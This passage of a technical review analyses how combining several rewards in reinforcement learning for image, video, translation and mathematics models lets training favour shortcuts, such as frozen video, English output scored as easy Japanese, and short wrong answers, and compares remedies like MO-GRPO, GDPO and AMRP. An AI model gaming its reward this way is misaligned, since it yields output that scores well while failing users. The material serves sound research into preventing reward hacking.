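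Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in VideoReward, a scoring model from the VideoAlign project. Its motion-quality score averaged −0.65 for original edits and −0.13 for frozen ones. These results cast some doubt on Meituan's account, because its motion reward was also based on a VideoAlign model. Meituan had retrained the model on its own ratings and used greyscale videos so that the score wouldn't depend on colour. Those changes may have made it respond differently to still video, but the sample frames are weak evidence that they did.

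Fu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for optical flow to HPSv3, at a weight they don't report. Dynamic Degree still fell, but more slowly. This was an easy test for the added reward, because the reward and Dynamic Degree both use RAFT to estimate flow. The remaining decline suggests that the gain in HPSv3 from reducing motion outweighed the loss in the flow reward.

### Which shortcuts a second reward blocks

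Suppose a shortcut changes the first reward by Δ₁, which is positive, and the second by Δ₂. The weighted sum changes by

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂

and training favours the shortcut as long as this total is positive. The second reward makes the shortcut unprofitable only if Δ₂ is negative and w₂|Δ₂| is greater than w₁Δ₁. The results above cover the main possibilities:

| Shortcut | Added score | Likely effect of the shortcut on that score | What happened |
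|---|---|---|---|
| Dull images that contain the right objects | Human preference (HPS) | Falls | Ratings improved |
| Still video | Optical flow | Falls, but not by enough | Motion fell more slowly |
| Distorted objects | Object detection | Hardly changes | Distortions remained |
| Still video | Temporal consistency | Rises | Motion fell on UniVideo |

Hong and colleagues found that Janus-Pro produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head under every reward they tried, including the combination. They collected 202 pairs of images in which both images had the same prompt and one had an obvious fault. HPS gave the image without the fault the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143. If neither score changes when a limb is duplicated, their weighted sum won't change either, whatever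 the weights.

Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward that targets the faults directly. They ask a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of a "no" as the score. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. Adding this reward to HPS and object detection on the larger Janus-Pro model raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.57 to 0.65 but lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.68 to 0.59. They attribute the lower aesthetic rating to less exaggerated colour, which many people would consider an improvement.

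When the added score does fall, but not by enough to prevent the hack, a larger weight can help. But the added score may itself be hackable. Optical flow measures how much the picture changes, so a character whose body warps from frame to frame can score as highly as one who dances. Fu and colleagues saw this in a comparison model that had the highest Dynamic Degree, 58.26, and produced visibly deformed characters. A large enough weight on optical flow might therefore lead a generator to produce warped videos instead of still ones.

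Li and colleagues tried to avoid both outcomes by building a new reward model. Besides the source and edited videos, the model receives the differences between successive frames of the edit,

Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

where xₜ is frame t, and tanh keeps large differences within bounds. They trained the model on pairs of videos to give the original edit a higher score than its slowed or frozen versions. They also trained it to score the original above a copy in which each frame had been shifted and rotated at random, which adds plenty of movement but none that belongs in the scene. When they left out the shaken copies, the model gave the original the higher score only 53% of the time, roughly chance, compared with 100% when it had trained on them.

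When this reward replaced the composite, average motion rose by 1% on UniVideo instead of falling by 61%, and it rose by 9% on CogVideoX-2b. In the earlier test with altered versions, the original edit got the highest score every time.

They also tested a simpler repair, which added a weighted score for how closely the edit's motion matched the source's to their original reward model. With a weight of about 0.85, an altered version still scored highest in 31% of cases, down from 51%. When they optimised the starting noise against this kind of sum, motion increased by 52%, whereas the composite had reduced it by 55%. The added term was too weak to decide every comparison between finished videos, but it had a large effect during optimisation. Scoring finished videos may therefore be a poor way to predict how a weight will affect training.

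Fu and colleagues added examples instead of another reward. For one prompt in six, they replaced four of the model's eight attempts with videos from stronger generators and trained the model to imitate them, so about one training video in twelve was an example. Dynamic Degree was 44.41, compared with 4.86 after training on HPSv3 alone and 48.61 for the starting model. The HPSv3 score was 7.32, compared with 8.10 after training on HPSv3 alone. Using examples for more of the prompts restored more movement and lowered the HPSv3 score further. With this method, developers don't need a formula for good motion, but they still have to decide how much reward to give up for more movement.

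### Prompts with different highest scores

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that several rewards can partly restrain one another, but argue that the underlying problem is pursuing the same target score for every prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, scored them with a single reward model, and found that the range of scores and the highest score varied by prompt.

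Many methods that optimise rewards directly minimise a loss of the form

L = C − (w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ)

where C is a constant that stands for the highest achievable total. Suppose that good images for one prompt can score up to 0.9, while good images for another can score no more than 0.6. Once the second prompt reaches 0.6, the only way to reduce its loss further is to find images that score well without being good. Ba and colleagues prove that a shared target can cause hacking on some prompts in this way, whether there is one reward or several. Changing the weights alters the balance between rewards but leaves the shared target in place.

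The problem arises because the loss keeps rewarding higher scores after an image is as good as its prompt allows. The constant can't be the direct cause, because it disappears from the loss's gradient. GRPO has no shared target, but it can have a similar problem. When all the outputs for a prompt are about equally good, the small differences between their scores may be mostly error, and dividing by the group's own standard deviation magnifies them. For this reason, Meituan divided by the largest standard deviation in the batch.

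Differences between prompts also make it harder to choose a weight for a second reward. In image editing, the weight needed to remove the incentive to copy was higher for harder requests. Rewarding motion poses a similar problem because a mountain view needs less of it than a dance. On the edits that Li and colleagues studied, human ratings correlated at 0.40 with how closely the motion matched the source video, a target that varies with the input, but at −0.09 with the amount of motion.

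Ba and colleagues give each prompt its own target. They generate a set of images for the prompt, score each image on every reward, and keep those on the set's Pareto front. When a new image scores below this front, training moves its scores towards the front using optimal transport. This method matches the new scores to those on the front so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Because the targets come from images the model has already produced for that prompt, training doesn't push towards scores that the prompt may not allow.

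This version of the method computes the fronts before training. Another version updates them during training, so the targets can rise, and Ba and colleagues reserve it for reward models that predict human preferences well. In their tests, CLIP correctly predicted which of two images people preferred in 60% of cases, HPS in 73%, and the two best models in about 88%. Ba and colleagues consider the weaker models easier to exploit. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and another human-preference score by 4.4%. During training, a vision-language model checks for early signs of such damage, removes the reward responsible and restores an earlier version of the generator.

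Ba and colleagues measure success by the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward at once. Their method achieved this for 48% of images with two rewards but only 17% with four, and human evaluators preferred its images nearly 80% of the time. The full method also removes weak rewards, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from giving each prompt its own target.

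## Translation: the reward that varies more decides

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that two rewards added with equal weights don't necessarily have equal influence in GRPO. They trained language models to translate English into Japanese that children and non-native speakers could read. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely a translation agrees in meaning with a reference translation. The other was jReadability, which rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. When they trained on the plain sum, readability rose and BLEURT fell in all three models.

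### Easy reading in the wrong language

The models were Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Sarashina, which specialises in Japanese. Each had about three billion parameters. GRPO compared eight translations of each sentence.

Llama was asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home into easily readable Japanese. A tenth of the way through training it still answered in Japanese, but by a third of the way it had switched to simple English. Its English reply scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a Japanese translation of the same sentence from a model trained with the researchers' own method scored 0.40 and 0.69.

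Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, explain that jReadability assumes Japanese input and tends to give other text higher scores. In their examples, two trained versions of Sarashina produced the same Japanese sentence, but the one trained with GRPO added a garbled copy of it in Latin letters. The addition raised readability from 0.74 to 1.0 and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72, so their sum rose by 0.15.

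The table gives average scores on the test set. The last column shows how GPT-4o-mini judged each trained model's translations against the untrained model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
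| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

By this judge's standard, only Llama got worse under GRPO. Sarashina lost some accuracy, but the judge still preferred its translations to the untrained model's about two-thirds of the time, so whether that run counts as reward hacking depends on how much accuracy the designers would give up for easier reading. For Qwen, MO-GRPO barely changed either score, yet the judge strongly preferred its translations, probably for some quality that neither reward measures.

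English-to-Chinese translation gave similar results, with a multilingual readability score called TRank in place of jReadability. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the score for text in the wrong language. With the penalty, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate against the untrained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. The failure involved both a faulty score and a poor balance between the rewards, and fixing either one raised the win rate nearly as much as fixing both.

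### Why the wider spread decides

GRPO adds the rewards first and then standardises the total. Ichihara and colleagues work out how strongly the resulting advantage A correlates with each reward Rᵢ in a large group:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + X) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i within the group, σ is the standard deviation of the sum, and X is the total covariance of reward i with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, X is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. For example, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Each weight multiplies its reward's standard deviation, so a reward's influence depends on the product of the two.

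Suppose a model produces four translations of one sentence, with these invented scores:

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | GRPO advantage | Total after normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.00 | −1.31 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.4 | 1.18 | −0.53 | +0.17 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.7 | 1.42 | +0.53 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1.60 | +1.31 | +0.09 |

The summed reward ranks the translations in the same order as readability alone, with the most accurate one last. The standard deviation is 0.041 for accuracy and 0.269 for readability, about 6.5 times as large. Both rewards have a weight of 1, but the GRPO advantage correlates almost perfectly with readability and at −0.99 with accuracy.

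A weight of 6.5 on accuracy would make the two spreads equal for this sentence. Another sentence would need a different weight, and the right weight for any sentence can change as the model learns. In the Japanese experiments, jReadability varied more than BLEURT throughout training, and its spread was largest for Llama, the model that hacked the reward most. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that sometimes answers in English will also produce more varied readability scores, so the hacking could have caused part of the spread.

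Leaving out GRPO's final division doesn't solve the problem. The division scales every total in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change how much each reward counts within that group. Without it, Llama's Japanese win rate rose only from 35.6% to 42.6%, and its Chinese win rate fell from 33.2% to 28.3%.

### Normalising each reward before adding

MO-GRPO, short for Multi-Objective GRPO, reverses the order of the two steps. It standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

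A = (R₁ − mean of R₁) / σ₁ + … + (R_K − mean of R_K) / σ_K

where K is the number of rewards. For the four translations, accuracy becomes 1.21, 0.73, −0.73 and −1.21, while readability becomes −1.30, −0.56, 0.56 and 1.30. Adding them gives the totals in the last column of the table. Translation B now comes first. Compared with A, it gives up 0.02 of accuracy for 0.2 of readability.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one correlates with the new advantage at 1/√K, whatever its original spread. With two rewards that is 0.71. Correlated rewards change the figure to

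(1 + Z) / √(K + Y)

where Z is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y adds up the correlations over all ordered pairs of different rewards. With two rewards, Z is the same for both, so their influence stays equal. It may also be very small. Accuracy and readability are almost perfectly opposed in the example, so each correlates with the total at only 0.07. The largest total is 0.17, when two rewards that agreed could easily give totals above 2.

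With three or more rewards, their influence can become unequal again. Suppose two of three rewards correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with the third. Each of the two has an influence of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the third. Two scores that measure nearly the same thing, like the two picture-quality scores used to train LongCat-Video, therefore still have more influence together than a single score that measures something else.

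Another proof shows that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks the outputs, whereas it can reverse GRPO's ranking. This is convenient when one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. It also means that a weight multiplied into a reward before normalisation cancels out, so anyone who wants accuracy to count double has to apply the weight afterwards.

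Results varied more outside translation. The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which a model repeatedly chooses among 50 actions and learns only from the rewards. Each action had a hidden value, which three rewards measured with different amounts of random noise, with standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 10. MO-GRPO found good actions faster, while GRPO learned the more precise rewards slowly or not at all. All three rewards favoured the same action on average, so the test shows a noisy reward outweighing a precise one without any real conflict between objectives.

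In a simulated control task, a two-jointed arm had to stay close to four targets, with one reward for each. The average total reward per step was 1.48 with MO-GRPO and 1.29 with GRPO, and the best possible was about 1.76. Results varied enough across the five runs that the gap isn't strong evidence by itself.

The instruction-following test used two opposing rewards. One came from a preference model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to the length of a reference. GRPO raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO barely changed the scores, leaving them at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter. It could also mean that the opposing rewards cancelled out and the model learned little. They report no separate evaluation of the answers that could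 show whether MO-GRPO balanced the two rewards or failed to make progress.

### Different scores with the same advantage

*GDPO*, from researchers at NVIDIA, normalises each reward in the same way, but does so because GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. In a group of two outputs with two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the better output an advantage of +1 whether it wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other. Normalising the rewards separately gives it +2 in the first case and +1 in the second. The number of combinations that receive different advantages grows much faster under GDPO than under GRPO as the group gets larger or more rewards are added.

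Some different combinations of rewards still receive the same advantage. Suppose two outputs pass only the first test and a third passes only the second. Each has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. *GDPO* presents this as a case that its method can separate, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards for each output are exact opposites, so the advantage is again zero.

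GDPO applies any weights after the normalisation, which keeps them from cancelling:

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₖAₖ

It then subtracts the average of these totals over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs without this step failed to converge. The step doesn't change the balance between the rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a further correction based on how the rewards correlate, but when applied to GDPO, this correction multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance either.

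These are some of the main results:

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| TACO programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 28.1% | 45.1% | 48.4% |
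| | Answers over the length limit | 78.0% | 11.8% | 10.8% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs, which makes the modest improvement more convincing. In mathematics, GDPO recovered nearly all the accuracy that GRPO had lost, but this model's AIME score was still no higher than before training.

Another tool-calling test left out the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy stayed close to GRPO's, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell to zero. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1, so correctness probably dominated most groups with or without the division. But when the correctness scores in a group tie, the division scales a difference in format up to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, a difference in format always produces a small advantage.

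In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they tested GDPO on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4%, while the share of answers within the length limit rose from 90.4% to 97.8%. An ordinary sum of the rewards gave 39.0% accuracy, and per-reward normalisation without the final batch-wide step gave 38.8%, so normalising the rewards separately can't by itself explain the drop. The batch-wide step, or the way Jiang and colleagues implemented it, is a more likely cause. In their tool-calling tests, though, GDPO was slightly more accurate than the sum, and with the larger model the version without the batch-wide step failed, ending below the untrained model.

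### When a reward has little left to teach

A method can give different reward combinations different advantages and still rank them badly. In the earlier weighted-sum example with four answers, GRPO gave a correct but long answer the same advantage as two short, wrong ones. Normalising each reward first gives the long answer an advantage of −0.73, the lowest of the four, and the wrong ones −0.42. MO-GRPO can fail outright when correctness and brevity conflict in this way.

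This happens because most of the answers are short. As more answers meet a requirement, normalisation makes each failure count for more. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the remaining one gets a brevity score of −3.87, whereas if half the answers are correct, each wrong one gets only −1 for correctness. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of GDPO, because a reward close to its maximum can still have substantial influence as long as it varies within groups.

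The remaining variation may also be mostly error, as it can be among images of about equal quality. Normalisation then makes differences in readability between 0.94 and 0.96 count as much as real differences between 0.2 and 0.9. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO with a single reward. For a given amount of noise, the lower bound on the error in one prompt's update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. SAW, a method for changing weights during training, addresses the same kind of noise.

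To test how much noise in an easy reward matters, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for a fixed, effectively random share of answers. With 10% of the length rewards zeroed, GDPO's final accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower than in a clean run. With 30% zeroed, it was 5.9 points lower, a loss of more than half of what training normally gained. Each figure comes from a single run, but the larger loss is hard to dismiss as chance.

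This amplification can also occur when GRPO standardises an ordinary sum of rewards. Wang (2026) gives an extreme example in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points, and a much smaller reward depended on how well the model predicted what it would observe next. On hard tasks every attempt in a group often failed, so the success reward was the same for all of them and most of the variation came from the prediction reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scaled that variation up to the usual size, which cancelled out the prediction reward's weight. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three runs the success rate ended at 1% or less. The models had learned to stay in situations that were easy to predict. Removing only the division brought performance back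 to the level of training without the prediction reward.

GDPO's weights would not cancel in this way within a group, because GDPO applies them after normalisation. If the main reward is constant, a prediction reward with a weight of 0.01 contributes a hundredth of its normalised value. MO-GRPO has no such weights, so the prediction reward would contribute its full normalised value.

### What equal influence assumes

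Normalising the rewards determines how much of one offsets a given change in the other. In the translation example, one standard deviation of accuracy counts as much as one standard deviation of readability, so a loss of 0.04 in accuracy cancels a gain of about 0.27 in readability. For another sentence, a small loss in readability might cancel a large gain in accuracy. When rewards share a meaningful scale, such as money earned and money spent on computing, designers would usually want the same trade-off throughout, which normalisation does not preserve.

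Nor is it always wrong for the more variable reward to decide. If all four translations are accurate enough for their readers, choosing the easiest one is sensible. Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that a reward with more spread carries a stronger learning signal and should count for more. Their method, DVAO, normalises each reward but then multiplies its weight by its standard deviation:

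A = (w₁σ₁A₁ + … + wₖσₖAₖ) / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₖσₖ)

The standard deviations in the numerator cancel those used in the normalisation, which leaves the weighted sum minus its group average. DVAO therefore ranks the outputs in a group exactly as GRPO does. Its denominator differs, which makes the advantages smaller when the rewards disagree. On the mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy and kept 99.9% of answers within the length limit. Both results were better than those of the ordinary sum and GDPO, so variance dominance evidently did no harm in these tests.

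The right treatment depends on what causes the spread, not on its size. In the bandit problem, most of the spread in the widest reward was noise, so shrinking it helped. In mathematics, correctness varies most on problems that a model solves about half the time, and the model may learn the most from those. DVAO has trouble when noise creates the spread. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the length rewards, it lost 10.2 points of accuracy, nearly everything it had gained from training.

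Some requirements shouldn't be traded off against other rewards at any ratio. A Japanese reader gains nothing from an English sentence, so no amount of readability should make up for the wrong language. MO-GRPO made wrong-language output much rarer in the Chinese experiments, but 5.6% of Llama's translations were still not in Chinese until the researchers added a penalty for it.

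## Mathematics: format and length improve while accuracy falls

Correctness in mathematics is also a requirement of this kind, because a neat layout doesn't make up for a wrong answer. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter language model, using GRPO with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the average sum of the three rewards rose by more than a third, while the share of correct answers fell by almost two thirds.

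### Five steps of training

The model trained on 10,000 problems and wrote eight answers to each. The accuracy score was 1 if the final answer matched the reference. The format score was 1 if the response contained only a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The length score was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and fell steadily to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

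| | Step 35 | Step 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 | −0.168 |
| Format plus length | 1.187 | 1.883 | +0.696 |
| Sum | 1.445 | 1.973 | +0.528 |

Over these steps, the policy soon began to produce mostly responses that were short and correctly formatted but wrong. This change fits the description of a shortcut ascent direction.

The length reward gave the model no direct reason to write very short answers, since 300 tokens earned as much as 2,700. The indirect reason was the 3,000-token limit. A response that hits the limit before closing its answer block loses the format and length points, and usually the accuracy point as well. Suppose a serious attempt at a hard problem runs out of room with probability t and otherwise earns both of the easier points, plus the accuracy point 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 2.6(1 − t). A quick guess that is right 5% of the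 time earns 2.05, so guessing pays better once t exceeds about 21%. With a reward for accuracy alone, t would have to exceed 92%. (These success rates are invented.)

The untrained model often reached the length limit on hard problems. Its length score was 87 out of 100 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but only 26 on AIME, a much harder American contest. Training also reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder problems. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500, from 55.3% to 33.8% on the intermediate AMC contest, and from 26.0% to 6.8% on AIME.

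The format and length scores also ended up measuring almost the same thing. After training with equal weights, they averaged 94.4 and 94.2, because a model that has learned the format loses either point only when it reaches the length limit before finishing. Finishing within the limit therefore counted about twice as much as answering correctly.

### Different answers with the same total

Yuan and colleagues call the list of an answer's separate scores its reward profile. Training on only the sum of these scores loses information, a problem they call reward-profile collapse and divide into two mechanisms. The first is profile aliasing, in which different profiles produce the same total. The table shows four profiles under equal weights and under a weighting that favours accuracy.

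| Answer | Accuracy, format, length | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tidy, short | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct, untidy, short | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Wrong, tidy, short | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct, untidy, long | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, a wrong answer in the required format earns the same reward as a correct answer in the wrong format. This matters because many of the untrained model's answers were correct but misformatted. On MATH-500, it got 86.4% right but used the required format only 47.6% of the time.

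In the last two rows, the wrong answer has a higher sum than the correct one, 2 against 1, which is a more serious problem than a tie. Slightly unequal weights would break every tie in the table but would not change this ranking. The accuracy-heavy weights only make the two scores equal.

Accuracy can improve even when a wrong answer in the right format earns the same reward as a correct answer in the wrong format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a much larger model with GRPO under this kind of reward, with equal weights on accuracy and format, and the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That run had no length reward and allowed at least 32,768 tokens per response, so the model could reason at length and still finish in the right format.

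### Fewer correct answers to learn from

The second mechanism is shortcut lock-in. Easy criteria improve first, and once most samples meet them but give wrong answers, few correct answers remain for training to reinforce. GRPO learns about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every problem were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at step 35's accuracy, and 47% at step 40's. Problems differ in difficulty, so the real shares were probably higher.

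The remaining groups still provide a strong training signal. If all eight answers are well formatted and short but only one is correct, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. But the correct answer is also short and may be a lucky guess, so reinforcing it won't necessarily bring back the longer reasoning that hard problems need.

An early fall in accuracy isn't always permanent. *GDPO* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on correctness and length earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, although under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Yuan and colleagues don't report a direct test of lock-in, which would change the reward weights after a model had collapsed and measure whether accuracy returned.

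### How AMRP sets the weights

Their remedy is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, or AMRP, which recalculates the weights during training. It keeps a running average μᵢ of each reward and updates it after every batch:

new μᵢ = 0.9 × old μᵢ + 0.1 × batch average

It tracks the variance of each reward in the same way and takes the square root to get a standard deviation σᵢ. The change in μᵢ since the previous step is Δᵢ. From these numbers it calculates three factors, called gates, for each reward. With the settings for mathematics, they are:

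- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)), where μ̄ is the mean of the running averages. It is large for a reward that lags behind the others.
- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ / (μᵢ + 0.001). It is large for a reward whose scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ). It is larger for a reward that has stalled or is falling.

The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive and rises smoothly with z. AMRP multiplies the three gates to get a priority Uᵢ = SᵢVᵢPᵢ, then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1:

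wᵢ = K Uᵢ / (U₁ + … + U_K)

where K is the number of rewards. These weights apply to the next training step.

This illustration uses the average scores at step 35 as the running averages. It assumes that format and length scored equally, every score was either 0 or 1, and nothing had changed since the previous step.

| | μ | Shortfall | Volatility | Progress | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
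| Accuracy | 0.258 | 1.40 | 2.69 | 0.69 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Format | 0.594 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Length | 0.594 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The correct but untidy and long answer would now earn 2.09 and the wrong but tidy and short one 0.91, so the correct answer would rank higher, as it should. With the scores from step 40, accuracy would get a weight of 2.87 out of a total of 3, leaving only 0.13 for the other two rewards combined.

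Although AMRP has three gates, in this setting it mostly puts weight on whichever criterion scores lowest. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, σ/μ equals √((1 − p)/p), so the volatility gate is another measure of how low the score is. The progress gate only varies between 0.47 and 0.97, because a running average of scores between 0 and 1 can't move by more than 0.1 in one step.

The rule does not treat accuracy as the most important criterion. Across the three benchmarks combined, the untrained model scored lowest on format, at 25.6, compared with 55.9 on accuracy. Starting from those scores, AMRP would have given format the largest weight. It would give even more weight to a trivial criterion that the model met 1% of the time.

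### What AMRP gained and gave up

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal fixed weights and with two rules from *DRBO* (Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization), by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025). Chen and colleagues wanted to stop a model's weakest score from holding back its overall performance. Their "inverse" rule divides each reward's preset weight by a quantity that grows with that reward's average score, so low scores get more weight. Their "delta" rule does the opposite of AMRP's progress gate and gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved, on the grounds that they have room to grow. Both rules also include a bonus for criteria that the algorithm has sampled less often.

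The table gives averages over the three mathematics benchmarks, out of 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed, 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
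| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP has by far the best accuracy and the lowest mean of any trained version. Its format score on AIME was only 43 because many responses reached the limit before they finished. If format and length count equally, AMRP beats the fixed sum when accuracy has more than 51% of the total weight, and beats the delta rule when accuracy has more than 73%. Giving accuracy that much weight is reasonable for mathematics, since a short, well-formatted wrong answer is useless, but that priority comes from the people judging the results, not from AMRP.

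The strongest evidence against the equal-weight run is in the three rows below it in the table. Each of those models beats it on accuracy, format and length, so it didn't have to lose accuracy to improve format or shorten its answers. Each also has a higher equal-weight sum, even though the equal-weight model was trained on that sum. The best possible answer under equal weights is correct, well formatted and short, but training evidently stopped improving before the model reached that point. These results are better evidence of lock-in than the training curves are.

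Giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of each other reward recovered 8.4 of the 18.4 points lost. Fixed weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for each other reward would rank the correct, untidy, long answer above the wrong, tidy, short one, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test them or report a run with accuracy as the only reward. Without these comparisons, it is hard to say how much of AMRP's gain comes from adapting its weights and how much from weighting accuracy heavily.

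Dropping the extra rewards is a serious alternative. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training a model with a reward only for correct answers inside the required tags. Since an answer outside the tags counted as wrong, the model learned the format without a separate reward for it. The researchers found more complicated rewards unnecessary and warned that such rewards could leave room for hacking.

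### How far to trust the smaller differences

AMRP's average accuracy fell to 57.0 without the shortfall gate, 56.3 without the volatility gate and 57.1 without the progress gate. Adding the gates instead of multiplying them gave 57.6. Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three signals help and that multiplying them works best.

The evidence for this is thin, because each figure comes from a single training run and most of the differences come from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The evaluation ran each problem 32 times, but with the randomness in the model's answers turned off, so the repeats add little information. The fall in AIME accuracy from 32.0 to 20.6 without the volatility gate amounts to three or four problems. On MATH-500, all the versions scored between 85.8 and 87.2.

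Another experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. One version of AMRP started from weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and the other from equal weights. AMRP recalculates its weights after every step in these experiments, so the preset weights applied only to the first step. The final accuracies were 57.4 and 60.7, respectively. Changing only the first step's weights can apparently shift accuracy by about three points, and removing a gate has barely larger effects. Keeping the accuracy-heavy ratio as a permanent multiplier gave 60.2, no better than AMRP without it.

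Yuan and colleagues also changed AMRP's settings one at a time. The default settings gave the highest accuracy, and the 11 alternatives averaged 57.4, about 20 points above equal fixed weights but only 1.5 above the untrained model. AMRP therefore reliably prevented the collapse, but its improvement over the untrained model is much less certain.

### Other training methods and other models

The collapse also depended heavily on the training method. The same model and the same three rewards gave these results:

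| Training method | Fixed weights: accuracy | Fixed weights: format | AMRP: accuracy | AMRP: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.53 | 94.36 | 60.72 | 70.19 |
| GDPO | 52.54 | 86.20 | 57.24 | 66.38 |
| PPO | 54.34 | 53.47 | 57.79 | 49.33 |

With GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them, equal fixed weights lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points and more than tripled the format score. AMRP's accuracy advantage shrank from 23 points to under 5. Accuracy fell even less with PPO, but the model learned the format much less thoroughly and its length score barely changed. PPO may have avoided the shortcut because it changed the model less.

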